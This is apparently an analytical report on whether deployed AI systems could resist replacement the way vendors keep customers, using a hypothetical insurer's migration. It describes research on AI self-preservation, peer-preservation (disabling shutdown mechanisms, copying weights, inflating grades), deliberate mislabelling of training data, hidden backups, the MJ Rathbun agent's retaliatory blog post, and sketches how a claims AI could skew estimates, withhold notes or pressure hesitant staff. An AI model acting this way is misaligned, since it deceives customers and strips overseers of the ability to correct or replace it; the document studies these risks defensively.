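DeepMind's researchers attribute most of the sabotage in their simulations to two kinds of overeagerness. Gemini sometimes recognised a scenario as fiction and played the part of a misaligned AI. At other times it pursued its assigned goal and ignored limits the user had not stated. Neither behaviour requires a wish to remain in use. A model that takes "complete the project at all costs" literally may obstruct its own replacement because being replaced would interrupt the project.

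Clearer instructions can remove much of the problem. In the labelling experiment, a stricter definition of "non-compliant" raised Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct labels to 92.2%, although the prompt still described the same unwelcome consequence. In some of its earlier errors, the model had exploited an ambiguity by treating obedience to general safety principles as compliance. But when Opus 4.8 was allowed to decline to answer under the looser definition, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls. An unclear task can't fully explain those errors, since the model could have declined.

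In the discussion of the audits, a member of the DeepMind team replied more generally that if behaviour depends too much on trigger phrases, that is itself "effectively a misalignment problem", because people will never manage to avoid every such phrase. The researcher was unsure how much a willingness to play a misaligned role differs from being "a hair-trigger away from being misaligned".

This reply seems right for a customer deciding whether a system is safe to rely on, because a system acting out a story can still harm them. The Comet passage came from a working product, and a business agent reads emails, web pages and documents that nobody has screened for dramatic language.

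For a customer who wants to know what caused the harm, role-play is still a different explanation from a persistent aim. A role usually depends on the text that set it up, so changing that text should end it, whereas a persistent aim should reappear in other tasks and under other instructions. Role-play fits the present evidence better. Some models plan to avoid removal when the prompt supplies a goal, a threat and an opportunity, but in most of the tests they stop when one of these is missing. The DeepMind team similarly judges that current Gemini models "do not appear to be coherently misaligned".

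These tests catch careless scheming more reliably than careful scheming. Hopman and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable system would probably recognise that the opportunities to scheme weren't worth the risk. Models may also notice that they are being tested without saying so. In DeepMind's simulations, this awareness usually made Gemini behave more safely, but sometimes Gemini concluded that it was being tested on its skill at deception and tried to pass. A near-zero rate is therefore strong evidence against a crude and common drive to survive, but much weaker evidence against a drive that a model would act on only when it had a better opportunity.

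### Harm without intent

People can lose control of a system that has no aim of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems to the point of existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in ability or an openly hostile machine. Existing trends and incentives would be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and traces it to many interacting systems instead of a single agent. In the pathway it models, the spread of AI displaces human labour until people can no longer afford basic needs.

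*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume technological progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. That assumption is very important to a forecast about civilisation but much less so for one customer, because an insurer whose staff have lost their skills depends on its AI system even if AI never improves again.

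If harm can occur without intent, a customer should prepare for dependence whether or not its AI system has aims of its own. Keeping staff in practice protects the insurer against an unhelpful vendor, a manipulative model and forgetfulness. Intent would still change how far the insurer could rely on a single precaution, because a system that aimed to stay in place might look for a way around a new backup procedure.

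An AI system's aim to stay in place would also change whom the insurer could ask for help in replacing it. If the dependence is undirected, the system may be the best available source of help, because it has handled the claims for years and can document rules that nobody else remembers. If the system aims to stay, the insurer has to check that documentation against other records, which the insurer may no longer have.

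## How vendors and AI systems adapt when a customer tries to leave

To keep a customer who is trying to leave, a vendor or an AI system has to detect that the customer is leaving, and it needs something it can change in response and enough time to change it. This process is a feedback loop, in which the result of each response becomes the signal for the next. A vendor's loop usually runs through an organisation whose managers set terms for many customers, while a deployed AI system's loop could run inside a single conversation.

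### The two feedback loops

In May 2026 Anthropic limited subscribers' use of its models through outside agent tools by moving that use to a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that angry users claimed to be switching to Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, and that OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of it. ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic are locked in a freebie war* (2026) reported that less than an hour after that offer, Anthropic raised the weekly limits on its own coding tool, Claude Code, by 50% until July 13. Anthropic may already have planned the increase, but if it was a reaction, a large vendor can adapt within an hour. The higher limits applied to everyone on four types of subscription, including people who had never thought of leaving.

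Vendors can also respond to individuals. TechRadar's *Got ChatGPT Plus?* reported that a ChatGPT subscriber who selected "Cancel Plan" could get the next three months at half price. BGR's *Some ChatGPT Users Are Saving 50% Off Their Plus Subscription* reported that its writer tried to cancel twice, once after more than a year as a subscriber and once after a month, and saw no discount either time. The cancellation software responds to each person immediately, but it can only make offers that staff have set up in advance.

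A vendor can also change which models it offers. According to Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)*, OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, after some paying users said they preferred its conversational style, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. A customer who stayed for that model had no individual say in either decision.

| | Vendor | Deployed AI system |
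|---|---|---|
| Signal of departure | Falling use, complaints, a rival's offer, a cancellation | A question about alternatives, a migration plan in a shared folder, a request to export data |
| Who decides | Managers, or software following their rules | The model, within its instructions and permissions |
| What can change | Prices, contracts, usage limits, features, the model | Advice, wording, effort, and any files or settings it can reach |
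| Speed | From under an hour to many months | Seconds or minutes |
| Customers affected at once | Everyone on a plan, or a chosen group | Usually one person or workplace |

An AI system may detect a customer's plan to leave well before its vendor does, because a manager may ask it to help draft the memo proposing the change. Some companion chatbots already react within the conversation to a much simpler signal, a user saying goodbye.

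### Four moves by the insurer

Suppose the insurer's claims system does aim to stay in use, and the insurer asks for an estimate of the cost of switching. The insurer stood to gain about 48,400 over three years by moving, so its vendor could cancel the gain with a discount of roughly 19,500 a year. The discount would reduce the vendor's revenue, and an account manager may need approval to offer it. The claims system can't offer a discount, but it may be writing the estimate. It could use the worst plausible figure for every risk and describe each risk in terms its reader cares about, such as audit findings for the head of compliance and overtime for the head of operations. The total could then be far too high even if each sentence in the estimate was defensible.

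Next, the insurer plans a pilot of the rival system on a sample of claims. The vendor might offer early access to its next model, propose success criteria that suit its product, or lend engineers to improve the current system while the pilot runs. The insurer would know that the vendor had an interest in all this, but might not think to discount advice from the current claims system in the same way. If staff asked that system to pick the sample, it could favour the kinds of claim it handles best. If they asked it to write instructions for the rival, it could leave out exceptions it had learned from experience.

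Then the insurer exports its data. A vendor can influence this step through export fees, file formats and the speed of its support desk, mostly under rules that apply to every customer and that the insurer could have read before signing. The claims records are probably in a database that the AI system can't withhold, but the system may control its own notes on staff corrections, unwritten rules and the reasons for unusual decisions. It could hand over an incomplete version, and nobody might notice until the new system started making mistakes.

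An AI system could also try to keep a copy for itself. Lynch and colleagues simulated an agent instructed to comply gracefully with a shutdown. In one run, Gemini instead copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to copy them. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the visible request and made a hidden copy elsewhere. Like their other scenarios, this one shows that a model can do this but doesn't measure how often one would. The copied files contained only memory, not weights, so somebody would still have had to run a model with them.

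Finally, the insurer sets a date to leave. The vendor can take a last offer to a senior executive, enforce a notice period, or let the customer go and try to win it back a year later. The claims system could focus on whichever employee seems least sure about leaving. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 could not send its concerns about a safety test outside the company, so it turned to a hesitant junior employee. It gave her evidence, came back with updates and helped her word a public question. It also warned her of the risk to her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. It was acting on a safety concern that the scenario made legitimate, and its own survival was not at stake. But an AI system that wanted to delay a migration could use the same method, repeatedly giving a worried claims manager new reasons to wait.

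If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, cancelling the contract ends the insurer's use of the model, however persuasive it has been. A claims system with no wider permissions could therefore stay in use only by influencing people before the cancellation takes effect.

### How much knowing the person helps

AI systems have become very good at persuading people in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Both the models and the debaters tried to shift how much strangers agreed with a policy, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional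 canvassers at raising money for charity.

The models' advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information they could supply. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. For the insurer, a long, detailed report against switching therefore looks more dangerous than a clever remark, especially if nobody has time to check it.

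In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. A model that could choose and combine tactics during the conversation raised it by 23.7 points, compared with 21.2 for the best single tactic, so adapting helped only modestly. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that a system trying to avoid replacement could encourage people who already doubt the migration to object, without having to convert its supporters. Still, signing a petition is a small act, and the researchers paid people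 to take part in the conversations.

A deployed AI system's knowledge of particular people is supposed to give it an advantage over a vendor, but the evidence for this advantage is much weaker. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. They gave some models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and politics. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than one. By comparison, GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed message. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added about 2.3 points over telling it only to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

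Some researchers report a much larger effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn an even chance into about 64%. But that experiment's baseline was human debaters, so the figure combines the effect of personal data with the difference between GPT-4 and a person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that other large studies found little gain from tailored messages over strong generic ones.

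Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more donations than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A claims system that misjudged what worried the finance director might have done better with a standard report.

Familiarity may matter more than personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about relationships every day for five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some received a profile of the user based on a survey, and some had no personal information. Personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information, but repeated use had more effect on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. The insurer's staff would have used the AI for a year before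 anyone proposed replacing it.

These experiments mostly gave models demographic facts, opinions or a few days of conversation. They didn't test knowledge of a workplace, such as who can veto a project or which deadlines are firm. That knowledge could be more useful than someone's age or politics to a system trying to avoid being replaced, but we can only guess how large its effect would be.

### The MJ Rathbun incident

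An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The AI Incident Database dates the incident to February 11, 2026.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. This makes it unlikely that a person was operating the account directly, but it doesn't rule out that someone had earlier told the agent to retaliate.

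The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had set up the agent with OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions and tools, and switched between models from several providers. According to the operator's account on The Shamblog, most instructions were only a few words long, and the operator neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, which also served as its memory. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had posed as an AI. These are one victim's careful estimates, and no record of the operator's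 messages is available to check them.

If the most likely account is right, the incident shows that an agent can treat a refusal as an obstacle, research the person responsible and choose its own way to pressure them, within hours. A vendor's sales department would rarely dare to act against one individual like this, or do it so quickly.

The incident is much weaker evidence that the agent aimed to stay in use. Shambaugh had rejected a piece of code and had no power to shut the agent down. The operator had told it to contribute code, and its personality file encouraged it to push back. The agent later apologised and made no further attacks, though it kept submitting code to other projects. Its behaviour looks more like the result of a bad combination of role and task than of a persistent plan.

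However, the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" entered the file. If the agent wrote it, part of its combative character came from its own edits, not from a choice by the operator or any model developer. A persistent aim could in principle develop this way, through notes that the agent reads at the start of every session. Nobody can now test whether that happened here, because the operator hasn't released the file's history or said which model was running at the time.

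### Would an AI system adapt better than a vendor?

A self-entrenching AI system might respond faster than a vendor and have more information about the people involved, but it would have much less opportunity to learn what works. A vendor sees many customers leave and can compare their reactions, whereas an insurer's AI claims system may face only one attempt to replace it while it is in use.

Sensible-looking attempts to keep customers can make more of them leave. Iyengar and Schleicher's *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a firm encouraged customers to move to cheaper plans. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of customers the firm had not contacted. The offer seems to have overcome their inertia and drawn attention to their past usage. By a standard calculation, a firm needs about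 720 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. An AI system that raised the subject of switching in order to argue against it could make the same mistake without detecting it.

A vendor can use such results to decide which customers should get an offer. Field studies by the marketing scholar Eva Ascarza found that firms kept more customers when they targeted those most likely to respond to an offer instead of those most likely to leave. This reduced departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-Odell Award for Retention Futility*.

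A deployed model also can't normally change its own weights. It can adjust to what a person says within a conversation, but without stored notes it starts the next one with no record of what worked. Separate instances may have no information about each other. For example, the instance that helped a manager with the cost estimate might have no contact with the one helping an engineer export data. None of them can ordinarily cut the price or rewrite the contract.

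Vendors can change a model's weights quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. In live comparisons, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor is also exploring training versions of Composer for particular organisations.

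This kind of training could also teach a model to resist replacement even if nobody intended it. Composer learned to break tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples and so the model avoided a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed and corrected both habits, and neither was related to keeping customers.

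The limits on a deployed AI system depend partly on how the customer sets it up. If the insurer gives the claims system persistent memory, the system could record that the finance director worries most about audits and use that note in any later session. The insurer can protect itself somewhat by having someone read these notes.

Instances of a model are less separate when they work as a team of agents. Agents that share a task list or a folder can leave information for each other, and copies of the same model may make similar choices without communicating. Lynch and colleagues warn that one agent could sabotage work it objects to, and the agent reviewing that work could stay silent because it shares the objection. They found the two failures in separate experiments and have not observed them together. The possibility is still a reason for the insurer not to let one model both prepare and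 judge the pilot.

Permissions can also give an AI system influence over the contract. An agent that manages the insurer's software purchases might be able to renew a subscription or let the deadline for giving notice pass. It still couldn't set the vendor's price, but it might not need to do so to stay in use. It is therefore plausible that an AI system would adapt better than the vendor within a single workplace where it has a long memory and broad access. In most current deployments, the vendor has more ways to respond and far better evidence about which ones work.

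The comparison is harder when the vendor sells through an AI system. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that listed those books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, with no significant differences among the five models tested.

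Disclosing the promotion made little difference. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% of people still chose a promoted book. When the model had instructions to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, but people were also much worse at identifying the promoted books.

A vendor could give similar instructions to an assistant inside a customer's business and also let it offer discounts. The assistant would then combine the vendor's power over price with an AI system's speed and knowledge of the staff. If the insurer's claims system began raising a new, well-targeted objection every time someone mentioned leaving, it might be pursuing an aim of its own or following one sentence in the vendor's instructions.

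## What remains after a change of vendor

Suppose the insurer cancels the contract, moves its claims records to a rival's system and trains its staff to use it. The old vendor can no longer raise the price or delay an export, so it has lost most of its leverage. What remains is a few reports in the old format, some employees who preferred the old interface, and a salesperson who may call next year with an offer.

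An AI system's hold could outlast the contract only if something preserved it, such as a file of weights, a page of notes or a trait in another model. Whatever preserved it would also have to be in use, because a file that no computer runs and no model reads has no effect. And the effect would have to favour the old system or that system's aim. If the new system merely has a similar fault, that is a separate problem for the insurer.

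### The same weights under another name

The insurer could unknowingly keep the same model after changing vendors, if the new vendor resells it under its own brand. Any tendency that training left in the weights would remain.

This is especially hard to trace with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In a November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use such models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on infrastructure in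 the United States. They power an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, few of whom can know which model they are using.

Running a model on American computers changes who can see the data, but not how the model was trained. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees cited an earlier finding that Chinese state-backed models "covertly censor and manipulate information pursuant to Chinese law". The finding concerned state-backed models in general, not Airbnb's customised assistant. Such censorship stays behind when the weights move if it comes from a filter on the developer's own servers, but if training put it into the weights, it moves with them, although further training may weaken it.

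However, a model with the same weights may behave differently under a new seller, which usually gives it different instructions, tools and permissions. In experiments by Hopman and colleagues, adding a passage from a commercial browser's prompt made one Gemini model misbehave far more often, with no change to its weights. The resold model also has no record of the insurer's staff or plans unless somebody hands over the old notes. This route could therefore preserve a general tendency, but probably not a campaign against one customer's migration.

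The insurer can't rule out the route without knowing what the new product contains. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want an AI "bill of materials", which would list a product's components. Without one, the insurer has to rely on what the seller says is in the product.

### Weights that no vendor can withdraw

An open-weight model can remain available after its vendor loses interest in it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI uploaded the full weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Once enough people have copied a model's weights, neither its developer nor a government can delete every copy.

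The House committees compare this with the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because a renamed model is harder to trace through other products than a radio is to find on a cell tower.

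The comparison works better for a country than for a company. A government that wanted to remove every copy of Qwen from American products would first have to find them, whereas Airbnb presumably knows where its copies are and can delete them. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. The companies have no contract to leave, and no developer can raise the price of copies they already hold. To switch, they would mainly have to fit another model to their applications, which took most of VentureBeat's respondents at least a few weeks.

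The developer still controls the next version. The committees note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company could probably keep running its old copy, but at the current pace of development that copy would soon fall behind.

The committees see this as a deliberate state strategy. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" as a way to create lasting dependence. This is fairly weak evidence of intent compared with Apple's emails, because researchers can describe a strategy without having authority over it. China's State Council does have that authority, and it called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", but influence is a broader goal than dependence. The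 two Republican chairmen who wrote the report's foreword are also arguing for a policy. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption creates dependence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", which requires less proof of intent.

None of these accounts involves a model with an aim of its own. Open weights would help such a model because no single company could shut it down, but somebody would still have to run it and pay for the computers. Anyone with the weights could also retrain it. The committees warn that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu. Someone with the weights might remove an unwanted tendency just as cheaply, if they knew it was there.

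### Notes, prompts and code

The old claims system also leaves behind text it wrote, which may include notes on staff corrections, instructions for using other software and a good deal of code. The insurer wants to keep this material because it contains rules that nobody else wrote down, but the new system will read it and act on it. An instruction to confirm every large payment with the old system would keep that system in use, whether it wrote the instruction as a precaution or to avoid being replaced.

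A model can take on a role and its grievances from such material. In the sabotage scenario built by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a minimal log of earlier events. It read the team's messages, reconstructed the role it had supposedly played for two months, including its objections to an experiment, and then acted on those objections. The researchers had invented this history, so no earlier model had held the role or the objections. A new vendor's model could conceivably take over those of a real predecessor in the same way.

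Some experimental evidence also suggests that notes change a model's behavior. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication of tests in which a model evaluates another AI agent that may be shut down. In one version, the model learns about its past dealings with that agent only from a memory summary. Across the tests, models generally did more to protect agents with a good record than agents with a bad one. The notes described the agent but contained no request to protect it.

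This route fails if the next system ignores the notes. The smallest model in the replication, Qwen3.5-2B, retrieved its memory in only about 46% of runs, but adding a one-sentence reminder raised that to 99%. A different model may also interpret the same sentence differently, which is one reason companies have to rework their prompts after a swap. Code is more durable than notes. If the old system wrote a check that rejects any report not in its own format, the check will keep rejecting those reports whichever model the insurer uses.

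The closest thing to a real case is MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that kept the same name and personality file while its operator switched between several providers' models. Nobody has compared its behavior under the different models, so it isn't clear how much of its character survived each change.

Text has a great advantage for the customer because people can read and delete it. The insurer could ask an employee to go through the notes and remove everything that concerns the old system's own position. That is tedious with ten thousand notes, but far easier than finding a tendency in a file of weights.

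### Traits passed on through training data

Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. According to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint that appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names owls far more often than before. Hughes reports that violent tendencies can pass between models in a similar way, even when the data contains no reference to violence. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA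 Artifact* (2026) notes that the original researchers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a small Qwen model.

The insurer would face this risk if it trained its new system on the old system's work. It might use 20,000 of the old system's claim summaries as examples, after removing every summary that mentioned vendors or software. The remaining summaries could in principle still pass on a tendency to favour the old system to the new one.

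How likely this is depends heavily on how closely the two models are related. The original study found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this limit with small models whose training histories are public. They trained students on number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal, and control students on lists from a teacher without one. The table gives the share of runs in which a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median increase among those runs.

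| Relation of teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of one model family | 18% | 1.9 |
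| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models occurs more often than chance would explain, but it is much weaker than between related models. The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out the runs with no measurable effect. A few runs showed much stronger transfer, with a largest increase of 61.1 points between models with different starting weights and data order. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and most had 160 million parameters.

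*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that an old model's traits would have a better chance of reaching the next model in its developer's lineage than a rival's model, at least if the developer's two models share a base. The study compares two variants of one 7-billion-parameter model, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason first. The researchers extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with a trait from each variant and found that it made the other variant's outputs more predictable, though less so for filtered lists of numbers. They found no consistent benefit between different model families.

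The training method also matters. Companies often adapt a model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA increased the unintended transfer of traits from a teacher model to a student, although it trains fewer weights. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest kind of adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights open to change. Full training needed far more data to produce the same effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had earlier attributed the whole effect to LoRA, but that now looks wrong, since Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all the weights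 of a small model.

Business documents can carry more of a model's bias than lists of numbers can. In a variant called phantom transfer, a biased teacher model answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes any answer that seems to reveal the bias. The bias can still pass to models from other families. Feng and colleagues review follow-up work which found that the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the bias, and that human readers could often identify them. This is closer to ordinary learning from slanted text. It may be the larger risk for the insurer because it doesn't depend on the models being related, though a careful reader might detect it.

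Developers train on the outputs of other firms' models on a large scale. The House committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models and replicate their abilities. A rival product might therefore have learned partly from the system the insurer is leaving. Such copying doesn't reproduce the whole model, though, and in a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios warned that it also lets the copier deliberately strip out safety measures. These studies of transfer also used traits far simpler than an aim of staying in use, which would involve recognising when removal is likely and choosing how to respond. Results for a preference for cats are a poor guide to whether such an aim would pass through a list of numbers.

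### Labels that shape a later model

A model could also influence its successors on purpose, if people asked it to prepare their training data. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was given such a task and chose labels partly for their effect on later training. Claude Mythos Preview showed the same pattern. It gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the prompt said that correct labels would help train away the behaviour shown in the transcript. The rate was 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence, so the threat of losing the behaviour roughly tripled the errors. When the stated consequence was reversed, the rate fell to 16.7%.

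The behaviour in question was another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusing on ethical grounds. The label could affect whether later models would refuse in the same way, but not whether Mythos Preview stayed in service. The prompt implied that the labels would be used to train a Claude model but didn't specify whether that model was the judge itself. In some of its written reasoning, Opus 4.8 treated the matter as personal and referred to "future versions of me", while elsewhere it objected only that an AI would learn not to refuse harmful requests.

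A system trying to stay in use fails if the insurer replaces it, but one trying to preserve a trait may not resist being replaced as long as its successor has the trait, much as Salib suggested. The danger then lies in how the successor is chosen and trained, rather than in the decision to replace the system.

The choice of transcripts also makes it hard to compare developers. Ten were about experiments designed to distress AI systems, and eight were about surveillance of citizens. Lynch and colleagues picked them for subjects that matter to Claude models, and didn't search equally for subjects that might influence other firms' models. In the same test, the error rate was 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 14.4% for Kimi K2.6 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those lower rates don't show that the other models are more reliable judges in general.

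The effect also appeared when the researchers had a model conduct a whole audit of another model and label the result at the end. When a correct label would have led to training against the refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, the three models made no such errors in 30 audits.

A stricter definition of the labels reduced Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it then returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to choose one. This is still an improvement for a customer, because missing labels are easier to notice than wrong ones. If the insurer had its old system grade examples for the new one, it could do so without telling the old system how the grades would be used, or have a person check a sample of them.

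### Similar conduct in different firms' models

The insurer might change vendors and meet the same kind of resistance from a model with no connection to the old one. Potter and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers all acted to protect other AI models from shutdown.

In their experiments, a "critic" model at a fictional AI company must either assess another model, the peer, or manage a server that holds the peer's weights. If the critic does the task faithfully, the company will shut down or delete the peer. In one of the six scenarios, the critic has to grade a financial report whose losses call for a C, and a C triggers the shutdown. In another, it has to move only recent files off a server that is about to close, and the peer's weights are dated too early to qualify. The researchers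 never tell the critic to protect the peer. They vary only the record of past cooperation, which gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

The researchers then count four kinds of misconduct: inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving well only under observation, and copying a peer's weights to another server. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, and refused tasks that would end in a shutdown. All the models gave some protection even to peers with a bad record, though less than they gave to trusted ones.

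The presence of a peer also made models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and in 1% without one. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found the same pattern in a separate experiment with four models. When the model had information about a peer, self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Companies that change systems often run the old and new ones side by side for a while, which is a roughly similar situation. Whether the old system becomes harder to remove during that period is worth testing.

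The cause of this behaviour is unclear. Potter's team lists four possible explanations: role-play, imitation of patterns in the training text, an overly broad idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve others. Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research that traced earlier results on self-preservation largely to prompts stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer experiments, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers one objection, but the models may still have been role-playing, because a file that scores the trust between two AI colleagues, followed by an order that will destroy one of them, closely resembles the start of a story.

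The replication in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* weakens the case that AI models are loyal to one another. When its researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, the four models they tested protected the human about as much. The models seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. Making a false report to protect a colleague is still misconduct, but the result gives no sign that AI systems would cooperate against a customer.

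For the insurer, such findings mean that changing vendors may not remove the problem, even though the old system has not survived in any useful sense. The models probably resemble each other because their developers trained them on much of the same public text and taught them similar lessons about avoiding harm. Some may also have learned from each other's outputs, so the eight models aren't eight independent cases. The new system could actively preserve the old one only if it had access to the old model's files. It would have that access if the insurer hosted an open-weight model and asked the replacement to delete its files, but not if the old model ran on its vendor's computers.

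### What counts as the same system

Whether an AI system has "survived" a change of vendor depends on what "the system" means. Four meanings are common, and each gives a different answer for the insurer.

| Meaning of "the same system" | How it could survive the change | What the insurer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Another seller runs the same model | The files, if it has access to them; otherwise the seller's word |
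| The same named character | The new model receives the old name, instructions and notes | The prompt and the stored memory |
| The same lineage | The insurer buys a later model from the same developer, perhaps through a reseller | Who trained the model, and from what base |
| The same aim | The new system steers towards the same outcome in changed circumstances | Its conduct when the stakes change |

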